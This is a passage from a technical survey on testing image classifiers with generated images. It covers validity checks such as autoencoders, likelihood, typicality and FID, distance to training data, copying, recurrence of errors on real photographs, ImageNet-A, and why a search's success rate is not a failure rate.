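These error rates are low because digits and clothes are easy to tell apart, whereas generated images are often borderline. The threshold also depends on which unrelated dataset the tester picks. When DeepXplore altered images of house numbers, SelfOracle classified 99% of the results as valid, and DAIV only 51%. Riccio and Tonella explain that DAIV classified the rest as more like CIFAR-10.

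Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced SelfOracle to warn that a self-driving car has met conditions missing from its training, such as rain or darkness. The score is the average squared difference between an image $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$, over all $n$ pixel values:

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - x'_j)^2.$$

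If the individual differences are roughly normal, the average of their squares roughly follows a gamma distribution. The program fits this distribution to the scores of ordinary images, and the tester chooses what share of ordinary images to reject by mistake. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.002. Rejecting 1% of ordinary images puts the threshold at about 0.015, and rejecting 0.01% puts it at about 0.019. An image that scores 0.017 is rejected at the first threshold but accepted at the second. This method needs no unrelated dataset, but the tester controls only how many good images are rejected, not how many bad ones are accepted.

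Riccio and Tonella found that on ImageNet both validators accepted every generated picture, including those from SINVAD, although people judged only 60% valid among the SINVAD pictures they agreed about. An autoencoder trained on so many varied photographs learns enough small-scale features to rebuild almost anything, so a meaningless patchwork of familiar textures passes. On house numbers, the validators rejected nearly all the black-and-white shapes that DeepJanus generated, while people accepted 61% of those they agreed about. The validators may well be right that these shapes are outside the distribution, since they look very different from photographs of house numbers.

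Dola and colleagues also added the reconstruction score to DeepXplore's search, so that it looked for errors that the autoencoder would accept. The modified search found 5.6 times as many valid errors on handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. But the same autoencoder guided the search and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from images that it wrongly accepts. A search can find an autoencoder's mistakes just as it can find a classifier's.

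### Why a high likelihood does not prove membership

Some generative models can compute a probability density, called the likelihood, for any image. One test of membership in the distribution accepts an image if its likelihood is at least as high as that of the training images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this test can fail completely.

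They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, but photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389. The difference is about 1.07 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values, or 3,300 bits per image, so the model's density for an average house number was about $2^{3300}$ times its density for an average CIFAR-10 image. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. Because of this problem, Dola and colleagues did not test DAIV on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

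An image can have a high density and still be an improbable draw, because the region where the density is high may be extremely small. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a normal distribution centred on a plain grey picture. With 3,072 pixel values and a standard deviation of 1, the density at the centre is about $e^{1536}$ times the density at a typical sample. But samples almost always lie close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units from the centre, so they look like static, and the plain grey picture practically never appears.

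They therefore proposed rejecting images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a single image, the test is

$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images and held-out images determine the margin $\varepsilon$. This worked in several cases where plain likelihood had failed, but the results for the same two datasets varied drastically from one generative model to another. An image of something else entirely can also have a typical likelihood by chance.

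Diffusion models have the same problem. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) changed the sampling process to aim for high density. This produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on how much noise was left when the change took effect, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an ordinary image also raised its likelihood. On photographs of faces, the model's likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the picture, with simpler pictures scoring higher. If a search for classifier errors rewarded high likelihood, it would therefore favour plain backgrounds and soft detail over the unusual scenes a tester wants.

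### The Fréchet inception distance

Papers on image generation usually report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. The program runs every image through the Inception-v3 network and records 2,048 numbers from a late layer. It then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these numbers for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

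Here $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores mean the sets are more alike. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

FID scores whole sets, so it can't show whether any particular image belongs to the distribution. It can even be zero for two very different sets, because it compares only the means and covariances of their features. If a feature follows a standard normal distribution in the real images but is −1 in half of the generated images and +1 in the other half, both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

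Collins and colleagues used FID to compare NatADiff's images with ImageNet's validation photographs and with ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. The table shows the scores for attacks on ResNet-50, including DiffAttack, one of the photo-editing attacks that SCOOTER tested.

| Images | Inception Score | FID to ImageNet validation set | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
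| Unaltered photographs | 55.0 | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| Plain guidance, random class | 38.3 | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| Plain guidance, similar class | 38.5 | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random class | 26.0 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar class | 43.2 | 51.4 | 95.9 |
| DiffAttack | 26.8 | 64.1 | 76.8 |

Collins and colleagues conclude that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more closely than those from plain guidance. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this holds for the targeted attacks, which aim for a random class and produce images closer to ImageNet-A (a distance of 77.3 against 92.4). The untargeted images, which aim for a similar class, are slightly further from ImageNet-A than those from plain guidance (95.9 against 92.7). The result was similar with Inception-v3, but with ViT-H the untargeted images were slightly closer (96.2 against 98.8). With ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the untargeted images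 fooled other classifiers most often, so the images that were hardest for classifiers in general were not the closest to ImageNet-A.

The first row of the table shows why these scores need cautious interpretation. Real photographs have an FID of 58.0 against ImageNet's validation set, which is worse than the 48.9 for images from Stable Diffusion. FID depends on which classes each set contains and how many images it has. Each NatADiff run had 2,000 images, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 2,048 features, and smaller sets tend to score worse. If the set of photographs was smaller than the generated sets, that alone could explain its poor score.

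A low distance from ImageNet-A may also partly reflect damage to the images. DiffAttack's images are even closer to ImageNet-A than NatADiff's, though DiffAttack only alters ordinary photographs. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the low FID of the original photographs, but that FID is 94.7 in their table, so the alterations must have brought the images closer. Among the attacks on ResNet-50, the sets nearest to ImageNet-A generally had the lowest Inception Scores. Both measures use the same network, which may respond to a damaged picture much as it does to a photograph it can't recognise. Damage doesn't always have this effect, since the visibly damaged images from the targeted attacks on ViT-H had an FID to ImageNet-A of 93.5.

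### The generator has its own distribution

Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned images from the web, which include advertisements, artwork and computer graphics as well as photographs. ImageNet's images also came from the web, but people filtered them by class. Even a generator that perfectly reproduced its training distribution, $Q$, would therefore not sample from the classifier's data distribution, $P$.

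The same kinds of picture may occur under $P$ and $Q$ but at different rates. Suppose one teapot picture in 50 is a drawing under $Q$, compared with one in 5,000 under $P$. A classifier that fails on drawings of teapots will then make that mistake 100 times as often on the generated pictures, even if every drawing is valid and well made. Weighting each image by $P(x)/Q(x)$ would correct for this in principle, but nobody can compute that ratio for photographs. Guidance and searches then shift the images further, so they no longer follow $Q$ either.

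Training the generator on the classifier's own training set reduces the mismatch, and building the distribution directly, as Madan and colleagues did with rendered scenes, removes it. But a generator that has seen only underwater sharks may not be able to draw one on sand. A generator trained on the whole web is more likely to manage it, but we can be less sure that the picture belongs to $P$.

### What to measure distance with

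In 2019, Dunn and colleagues checked whether their generator had copied its training data. They picked ten generated digits that looked similar to the training set and searched all the training images for the nearest one to each. The table compares the distances they found with the changes that perturbation attacks typically make.

| Measure | Distance to nearest training image | Typical perturbation |
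|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels that differ | 508 | under 40 |
| Sum of the differences | 22.8 | under 5 |
| Square root of the summed squares | 3.28 | about 1.5 |
| Largest difference at any pixel | 0.838 | about 0.1 |

An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, so these images were clearly not small perturbations of training images. Dunn and colleagues describe this as a simple sanity check, for which ten images may be enough. But they did not measure how far ordinary test digits are from the training set. Two people's handwritten 3s can easily differ at hundreds of pixels, so the table doesn't show that the generated digits were unusual.

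Pixel distances are even less informative for photographs, because a slight sideways shift produces a large distance, so researchers usually compare codes from a separate vision network. If $u$ and $v$ are the codes of two images, scaled to length one, their cosine distance is $1 - u\cdot v$, which is zero when the codes are identical and one when they are perpendicular.

The choice of network determines which differences between images affect the measured distance. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, so its codes mainly reflect things that a caption would mention. DINOv2 was trained on images without captions or labels, and its codes tend to retain more about shape, texture and layout. A familiar object in an odd pose may therefore be close to the training images by CLIP's measure and far from them by DINOv2's. The features of the classifier under test are a poor choice for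 measuring images made to fool it, because a hidden perturbation is designed to change those features and can make a picture seem far from the training images of its class when nothing visible has changed.

Distance from an image can also be defined by probability. Squared pixel distance corresponds to a normal distribution centred on the original image, which makes small changes in any direction more probable than large ones. In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023) replace this distribution with a generative model fitted to that one image, so that "close" means "probable as a version of this picture". They can train the model on copies of the image that are rotated, resized or bent in ways that keep its meaning, or fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model on the image.

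Their attack, AdvPP, then samples from the product

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{victim}}(x)\; p_{\text{distance}}(x),$$

where the first factor is high for images that the classifier assigns to the chosen wrong class. On MNIST, they generated 1,800 digits and discarded attempts that did not fool the classifier. Annotators still recognised the original digit in 92.6% of cases. A picture can therefore be far from its source in pixels but close in meaning. However, this measures distance from one source image, and each source needs its own model. Measuring distance from a million training photographs in this way would take a million models.

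### Comparing with held-out images

An image's distance from the training data means little unless we know how far away an ordinary new image would be. In high dimensions, as on the spheres that Gilmer and colleagues studied, almost every new sample is far from all the training samples.

Suppose a vision network turns images into codes of 768 numbers, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Two random codes are then about

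$$\sqrt{2 \times 768} \approx 39$$

units apart, and nearly all pairs are within three units of that figure. With a million training codes, the nearest one to a new code is still about 35 units away. A generated image 35 units from its nearest neighbour is therefore as close to the training data as any ordinary new sample. One at 45 units would be further away than practically any genuine draw, so it would not be in-distribution.

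Real features are not independent, so the effect is weaker. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that natural images of one class have 20 dimensions. With that many, two random codes would be about 6.3 units apart, and the nearest of a million would still be about 2.5 away.

The remedy is to measure the same distance for real images that played no part in training. Suppose the nearest-neighbour distances of 10,000 held-out photographs have a median of 0.30, with 95% below 0.45 and the largest at 0.70. Four generated errors could then be read as follows:

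- At 0.05, the image is probably a near-copy of a training photograph.
- At 0.31, it is about as new as an ordinary test photograph.
- At 0.48, it is further from the training data than 95% of real photographs, but still within the range that real photographs reach. This is the best candidate for an error that is both distant and in-distribution.
- At 0.90, it is further away than any of the 10,000 photographs, and may well be outside the distribution.

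The same comparison works for a whole set of images. If 200 out of 1,000 generated errors have distances above 0.45, that is four times the 50 expected from held-out photographs. But the generator's style may have moved all its images away from the training data. To check this, one should also measure the generated images that the classifier gets right. If 200 out of 1,000 of those are above 0.45 too, the errors are no more unusual than the generator's other output.

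The held-out photographs must also exclude near-duplicates of training images, which would lower the held-out distances and make the generated images seem more novel than they are.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, applied a calibrated test of this kind to radar images. They used a classifier to convert a reference set of images into feature vectors, scaled each vector to length one and measured the distance to its first, tenth or hundredth nearest neighbour in the set. They set the threshold so that 99% of the reference images fell below it. On separate images produced in the same way, the test flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% as outliers, close to the intended 1%, depending on the classifier and the choice of neighbour. The test also flagged every image in a set of photographs of everyday objects and every image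 of pure noise.

### Copies of training images

A generator can reproduce an image from its training set, especially if it has trained on too few images for too long or has seen the same picture many times. The copy may then pass for a new image that the classifier gets wrong. What the error means depends on where the original came from:

- If the original is in the classifier's training set, the error is not far from the training data. The classifier probably gets the original right, so the error may come from a hidden perturbation or from small changes in the copy.
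- If only the generator trained on the original, the result is in effect a real photograph that is new to the classifier. The error may be informative, but the generator deserves little credit for inventing the scene.
- If the original is in the classifier's test set, the search may only have found an error that ordinary testing would have revealed.

A check for copying therefore has to cover both the classifier's and the generator's training sets, because measuring distance only to the classifier's training images would miss the second and third cases. If the generator was trained on images from the web, this means searching an enormous collection that may not be public.

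When the generator's training data are available, a simple count can reveal copying even if no single image is an obvious duplicate. Researchers can train the generator on a random half of the real images, hold out the other half, and then find the nearest real image in either half to each of 10,000 generated ones. If the generator has learned only the general distribution, about 5,000 of these should come from each half, give or take 100. If 6,000 come from the training half, the generated images are too close to that half to be independent draws.

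Some filters for realism may make copying worse. An autoencoder will accurately reconstruct a near-copy of a training photograph, and the copy will usually look real to people. If a program generates many images and keeps those with the best scores, copies are among the most likely to be kept. Reporting the shortest distances to the training images, as well as the average, would reveal this copying.

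### Whether distance predicts error

Rainey and colleagues tested the expectation that a classifier fails more often on images that are far from its training data. They trained networks to recognise ten classes of object in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They tested the networks on simulated images without the noise, real radar images taken from similar angles, and real ones taken from much higher up. The table gives the total results for the four networks they examined most closely.

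| Images | Flagged as outliers (%) | Accuracy on images not flagged (%) | Accuracy on outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.5 | 95 | 77 |
| Simulated, without noise | 74 | 98 | 95 |
| Real, similar angles | 27 | 84 | 67 |
| Real, from higher up | 88 | 62 | 54 |

Rainey and colleagues conclude that detecting outliers can't replace measuring a classifier's performance, and the second and third rows support this. Nearly three-quarters of the simulated images without noise counted as outliers, yet the networks recognised almost all of them. Far fewer of the real images from similar angles were outliers, but the networks made many more mistakes on them. Removing the noise changed the images' features in the networks a lot without making the objects harder to recognise.

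Within each type of image, however, accuracy was lower on the outliers. The gap was largest, at about 17 to 18 percentage points, for the noisy simulated images and the real images taken from similar angles, and all four networks showed it for both types. For the other two types the gap was small, and one network did better on the outliers. Only 53 results for the real images taken from higher up were not outliers, so that row is weak evidence.

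Rainey and colleagues also compared 50 networks to see whether those that flagged fewer outliers were more accurate. The correlation was statistically significant only for the real images from similar angles, where it was 0.36. Because this comparison is between networks, it doesn't show whether a given network is more likely to fail on a distant image, which is the question that matters for generated errors.

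A network's failure far from its training data may also be avoidable. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, studied an artificial mathematical task with a known rule. For 56.3% of the questions far from the training data, a model that had found the right rule could determine the answer from that data. Groups of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to these questions, and measures based on distance marked the questions as the most uncertain. Distance gave good warning of the networks' errors but was a poor guide to which questions could be answered from the data. The task did not involve images, but it suggests that an image's distance from the training data isn't enough to show that a classifier's mistake was unavoidable.

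For photographs, a fairer test would group held-out images into bands by their distance from the training set and measure the classifier's error rate in each band. Researchers could then do the same with generated images chosen without regard to the classifier's answer, keeping only those whose labels people had confirmed. If, in the most distant band, the classifier misclassified 10% of real photographs but 40% of generated images, distance could not explain the difference. The more likely cause would be the generator's style or a difference in content that the distance measure does not capture.

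## Whether the errors recur on real photographs, and how often

A classifier's error on a generated image may depend on a quirk of the generator, even when people agree on the image's label and the image lies at an ordinary distance from the training photographs. For example, the generator might draw every jeep in snow with a blunt, plough-like front. Testing the classifier on photographs of real jeeps in snow would reveal this, but estimating how often it will make the mistake in use takes a separate calculation.

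### Three comparisons and their controls

Suppose a search finds generated pictures of jeeps in snow that a classifier labels "snowplow". Three comparisons help to show whether jeeps in snow really are a problem for it:

- Compare real photographs of jeeps in snow with real photographs of jeeps elsewhere. If the weakness is real, the classifier should make more mistakes in the snow. People must check the labels in both groups, because an image search for "jeep in snow" also finds jeeps fitted with ploughs.
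- Compare generated jeeps in snow with generated jeeps elsewhere. The jeeps elsewhere are a control for the generator's style and its mistakes, so they must come from the same generator at the same settings, with any search or adversarial guidance switched off.
- Compare generated jeeps in snow from several generators. A fault in one generator's jeeps is less likely to appear in another's, though generators trained on similar web images may share some faults.

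If the classifier misclassifies 20% of the generated jeeps in snow and 18% of those elsewhere, snow accounts for about two percentage points and most of the errors have some other cause. If it misclassifies only 0.3% of those elsewhere, either the snow or something the generator adds with it matters.

### The error rate on unguided images

Unguided images are the easiest control to produce because anyone who has run a search already has the generator, but mistakes are easy to make. The control should use the same class prompts, number of denoising steps, and method of saving and resizing images as the search, and it should include every image, however the classifier labels it. A typical genetic search discards starting images that the classifier already gets wrong, so using the ones it keeps as the control would give an error rate of zero.

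The most precise measurements are in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, by Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, who built the early program that captions misclassified pictures. They prompted the text-to-image model Imagen for "a realistic photograph" of each of three ImageNet classes and ran a ResNet-50 classifier on the results. The classifier mislabeled 0.11% of the Persian cats, 0.48% of the flies and 0.93% of the crayfish. They counted an error only if the classifier's top three labels included neither the true class nor a close relative.

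The error rates on ImageNet's test photographs of these classes were 16%, 8% and 18%. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen's images show more typical examples of each class than photographs do. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class and many wrong labels, which may account for part of the gap.

Other generators gave much higher error rates. The same ResNet-50 recognised only 18 of 30 plain pictures of flies from DALL·E 2. Zhu and colleagues measured an error rate of 4.1% on Midjourney's plain pictures of animals, and the classifier tested by Maryam and colleagues failed to recognise 13% of Stable Diffusion's teddy bears. The studies used different classes and counted errors differently, but their rates range from 0.1% to 40%, so researchers can't safely use a baseline from another study. The error rate on ordinary test photographs can't serve as the baseline either, because it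 can be far above or far below the rate on unguided images.

Some of the baseline errors may come from Imagen generating the wrong object rather than from the classifier mislabeling the right one. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 of Imagen's pictures, ten from each of 200 classes. Of these, 3.95% showed the wrong class, and in 1.45% the object was not even closely related to the right one. Both figures are higher than the baseline error rates for cats, flies and crayfish, so Imagen must generate those three classes more reliably than most.

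### Adding a detail to the caption

With these baselines, Wiles and colleagues could measure how much one detail in a caption contributes to an error. For each caption, they generated pictures until the classifier had given a particular wrong answer 20 times. For plain pictures of Persian cats, this took 9.1 million images.

| Class and added detail | Any error, plain prompt (%) | Any error, with detail (%) | Particular wrong answer | That answer, plain prompt (%) | That answer, with detail (%) |
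|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, green background | 0.11 | 0.64 | snow leopard | 0.00022 | 0.0032 |
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48 | 4.11 | bee | 0.0014 | 0.72 |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93 | 6.31 | chain-link fence | 0.00047 | 1.73 |

The flower and the net make these particular mistakes hundreds or thousands of times more common. Chance can't explain such increases, since a rate based on 20 errors has a typical uncertainty of about 22%. But even with the net, the classifier labels fewer than 2% of the crayfish as fences.

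The program can miss a more important detail. It missed the effect of snowy backgrounds because plain prompts rarely produce them. When Wiles and colleagues tested the classifier on Persian cats walking in snow, it labeled them "snow leopard" five times as often as cats on a green background, and its total error rate rose to 8.15%.

To check that Imagen was not the cause of the errors, they generated 30 pictures per prompt with DALL·E 2. Adding the flower raised the number of flies labelled "bee" from zero to nine, and adding the net raised the number of crayfish labelled "chain-link fence" from zero to four. With Stable Diffusion, failures rose from one to two for flies and from four to 16 for crayfish. The net therefore increased errors with all three generators, but the Stable Diffusion evidence for the flower's effect is weak.

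### The same details in photographs

Wiles and colleagues also collected 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search. The classifier labelled two of the flies on flowers "bee", and none of the plain flies. It labelled four of the crayfish in nets "chain-link fence", and none of the plain crayfish. These numbers are small. If the flower made no difference, two errors among 60 photographs would both fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time. If the net made no difference, all four errors would fall in the net group about 6% of the time.

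A larger test covered 36 more confusions that the program had found. For each prompt, Wiles and colleagues downloaded the first 100 photographs and averaged the results of five separately trained ResNet-50s. In six of the 36 cases, the networks made the same mistake on real photographs, and made it more often when the search included the detail. Four of the six are shown here.

| Class, added detail and wrong answer | Generated, plain (%) | Generated, with detail (%) | Photographs, plain (%) | Photographs, with detail (%) |
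|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, flying: "hummingbird" | 0.0032 | 7.35 | 1.10 | 10.31 |
| African chameleon, orange and white, holding a stick: "agama" | 0.15 | 1.01 | 1.70 | 4.35 |
| Lighthouse, on a small island at the horizon: "submarine" | 0.041 | 12.5 | 0.38 | 2.68 |
| Lighter, with a flame: "candle" | 5.37 | 41.67 | 0.65 | 2.63 |

In these cases, the effect had the same direction in photographs as in generated images, but not the same size. Showing a robin in flight made the classifier about 2,300 times as likely to mistake it for a hummingbird in generated images, but only nine times as likely in photographs. Plain generated robins almost never cause this mistake, while ordinary photographs of robins sometimes do, perhaps because some already show the bird in flight. By contrast, the classifier mistook lighters for candles far more often in generated images than in photographs, with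 or without a flame. The rates for photographs also depend on very few images, because 2.68% of 100 is fewer than three.

In the other 30 cases, none of the five networks made the particular mistake on any photograph, with or without the detail. Wiles and colleagues think they had too few photographs. This is a good explanation for the rarer mistakes, but others were common on generated pictures. ResNet-50 labelled 75% of the generated white envelopes with a red dot "ping-pong ball", and 42% of the white, fluffy feather boas "Maltese dog". Four more mistakes that didn't recur had rates between 12% and 18% on generated pictures. If the true rate on photographs were 12.5%, the chance of seeing no such error in 100 of them would be less than one in 600,000. Either the search engine returned other kinds of envelope and feather boa, or the errors depend on how Imagen renders them.

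### Plates in the grass

Test results can also be misleading if a generator consistently produces an unusual version of an object, even if every picture is valid. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that a ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the plates that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". Nearly all of Stable Diffusion's plates were empty, while the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, so the missing food may explain the errors better than the grass does.

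To separate the two causes, they built a generator called ImageNet\* that draws each class as it appears in ImageNet. It uses textual inversion, which adds a new word for the class to Stable Diffusion's vocabulary. Training leaves the diffusion model fixed and adjusts only the word's code, until prompts containing the word make the model reproduce the class's training photographs as closely as it can. The new word can then go into any prompt, such as "a photo of a [word] in the grass".

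In images generated with the new word for plates, the classifier recognised 90% of plain plates, 75% of plates in the grass and 6% of empty plates. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower with grass and 84 points lower without food. Vendrow and colleagues also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and these photographs supported the explanation that missing food lowers accuracy more than grass does.

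So the first experiment found a real weakness but suggested the wrong cause. Collecting photographs of plates on lawns would have helped little if those plates also had food on them. Checking unguided Stable Diffusion images would probably have exposed the mistake, because nearly all the plates in them were empty too.

Vendrow and colleagues then used ImageNet\* to test many classifiers on 23 changes to background, weather, lighting, style and other attributes. They compared each changed set with plain images generated from the same learned words, so any effect of the general look of generated images largely cancels out. Classifiers with higher accuracy on plain images also tended to do better on changed backgrounds, but their advantage was much smaller on changed lighting.

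Their quality filter, which uses CLIP to remove images that don't match the class or the requested change, may hide some errors. About 93% of the plain images passed, but only 48% of those in rain and 30% of those with a person added. Like RiskyDiff's conformity term, the filter favours objects that CLIP recognises easily, so the measured effect of rain may be smaller than the true effect.

Real photographs need the same label checks. Vendrow and colleagues asked crowd workers which images showed the requested class and which showed the requested setting. The workers picked ImageNet\*'s images more often than photographs from the search engine Bing on both questions. Photographs retrieved from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, showed the requested setting about as often as ImageNet\*'s images but the requested class less often.

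### Using a generated image to look up real ones

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, by looking for real photographs in which a model reports an object that isn't there. They use generated images only as queries to search for these photographs, not to judge the model.

For each object, such as a leopard, the program works as follows:

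1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might make a model report a leopard by mistake, without mentioning leopards.
2. A fast diffusion model turns each description into a picture. The program then adjusts the description's numerical code $C$ to reduce
$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"} \mid g(C)) \;-\; \log\left(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{leopard} \mid g(C))\right),$$
where $g(C)$ is the picture. The first term pushes the tested model towards answering "Yes" when asked whether it can see a leopard. The second penalises pictures in which a separate object detector finds one, so that the program doesn't simply draw a leopard.
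3. For each final picture, the program retrieves the 20 most similar images, as measured by CLIP, from a collection of billions of web images. It keeps those for which the tested model answers "Yes" and the detector finds no leopard.
4. For each image it keeps, it retrieves 50 more that are similar but not near-duplicates, tests those too and groups the successes by content.

This procedure filters out hidden perturbations, because photographs with similar content won't contain the generated picture's pixel pattern.

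Augustin and colleagues ran the program on three models and 380 objects. The program and a version that searches directly with the written descriptions together found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 groups. For the model PaliGemma, searching with the optimised pictures found 222,000 images, and searching with the descriptions alone found 99,000. The optimised pictures also uncovered less obvious mistakes. PaliGemma reported leopards in photographs of beads, perhaps because "leopard beads" exist. For another model, when the object was a dam, the descriptions found images of waterfalls and other water, while the optimised pictures also found orange leaves, bare feet and cartoon frogs.

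These are real images from the web, though as the frogs show, not all are photographs. People checked ten images per object from PaliGemma's results. The object was present in 5.2%, and 7.8% were ambiguous, leaving 87% as confirmed errors. Augustin and colleagues made the same check on 137 apparent false alarms from POPE, an older benchmark for this kind of mistake. The object was present in 25.5% of those, and another 22.6% were ambiguous.

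Some of the errors depend on how the question is worded. When Augustin and colleagues tried 11 other wordings, two of the models still wrongly answered "Yes" about 80% of the time. PaliGemma did so 72% of the time on average, but only 31% of the time with a wording close to one used in its training.

A harder benchmark uses only images that also fooled two further models and that two people confirmed did not contain the object. Four models not used in the selection correctly answered "No" for 41% to 77% of these 1,341 images, compared with 93% to 97% on POPE. The errors therefore also occur in models that the program did not search against. But none of these figures measures how often a model reports absent objects in everyday use, because every image in the collection was chosen for having fooled some model.

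### ImageNet-A and what natural errors look like

Collins and colleagues compared NatADiff's images with ImageNet-A, the usual reference for natural errors. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built it from real photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse with one another and downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They then ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of every picture and dropped the picture if either network was right on any crop or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They limited how often each confusion could appear and selected clear pictures by hand, which left 7,500. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those.

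After looking at tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that many errors come from backgrounds that often accompany another class. The networks associated feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Wiles and colleagues traced similar errors on generated pictures to the training data. A classifier had labelled one of their generated mushrooms "snail". The ten training photographs most similar to it, as measured by the classifier's features, were all of snails, with backgrounds like the one in the generated picture, such as a human hand. The nearest training photographs of mushrooms had no such backgrounds.

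A test set built from one model's mistakes can't be used to rank models fairly. Suppose two classifiers each get 10% of photographs wrong, and half of each one's mistakes are shared with the other. On a test made only of the first classifier's mistakes, the first scores 0% and the second 50%, although they are equally accurate. ImageNet-A was collected from the mistakes of a ResNet-50, and a newly trained ResNet-50 still scored only 2.2% on it, so most of these errors come from the network's design and training data rather than from chance differences in one training run.

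Choosing images that classifiers get wrong also picks up mislabeled images, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* found for ImageNet-Hard. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced this problem in ImageNet-A by checking every image, and they estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

ImageNet-A's photographs are unaltered but not typical of ImageNet. The Fréchet inception distance between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation photographs is about 50, compared with about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test photographs. Wiles and colleagues generated two sets of errors from captions of ImageNet-A's pictures, and measured both as slightly closer to ImageNet than ImageNet-A was. A generated error can be a plausible photograph without resembling ImageNet-A.

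Models have improved greatly on this collection. The table combines the original results with those from *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an image model of that name, and *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | How it classifies | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | trained on ImageNet | 2.2 |
| ResNet-152 | trained on ImageNet | 6.1 |
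| DeiT-base | trained on ImageNet | 28.2 |
| DINOv2 | simple classifier on fixed features | 81.7 |
| DINOv3 | simple classifier on fixed features | 86.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | matches images to class names | 90.5 |
| Perception Encoder | matches images to class names | 92.6 |

The best score is slightly above the estimated human score, so wrong or debatable labels may account for many of the remaining errors. Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion captioned web images, which could include some of ImageNet-A's photographs. The score also depends on the model's size. The smallest version of Perception Encoder, whose image network is about a twentieth as large, scored 62.4%.

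The best models of 2025 correctly classify most of the ImageNet-A photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong in 2019. The dataset still shows how older classifiers fail on real photographs, and many papers on generated images still test those classifiers. To see how a current model fails on real photographs, someone would have to repeat the filtering with that model.

### Why a search's success rate is not a failure rate

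Suppose there are 1,000 objects, each photographed from 1,000 angles, and every photograph is equally likely to appear in a test. One classifier is wrong about each object from exactly one angle. A second is wrong about one object from every angle and never wrong about the other 999. Both have an error rate of 0.1%.

A search that starts from any photograph and tries every angle of the same object has a 100% success rate against the first classifier. Against the second, it succeeds for one object in 1,000. A third classifier that is wrong at 100 angles for every object has an error rate of 10%, a hundred times that of the first, but the search's success rate is again 100%. The success rate depends on how the errors are spread out and how far the search may go, and only weakly on how many errors there are.

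The number of attempts matters as well. The genetic search that Maryam and colleagues ran can generate up to 6,250 images from one starting code. Even if those were random images and the classifier erred on 0.1% of them, the chance of at least one error would be

$$1 - 0.999^{6250} \approx 99.8\%.$$

With the limit of 100 queries in Adversarial Scenario Attack, the same calculation gives about 10%. A real search finds errors more often than random sampling does, so its success rate is even less informative about the error rate. In Madan and colleagues' two-box task, for example, the search found errors from almost every starting point, even though the networks were over 99% accurate.

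### Recovering the true rate

The direct way to measure an error rate is to draw random images and count the errors, but this takes many images when errors are rare. In an example from *CAMERA* (2022), a paper on estimating rare failures, the true rate is 0.1% and the estimate should typically be within 0.01 percentage points of it. The variance of the estimate is $p(1-p)/n$ for a true rate $p$ and $n$ samples, so this precision requires about 100,000 images. At 1.9 seconds per image, the speed Maryam and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion, generating them would take more than two days.

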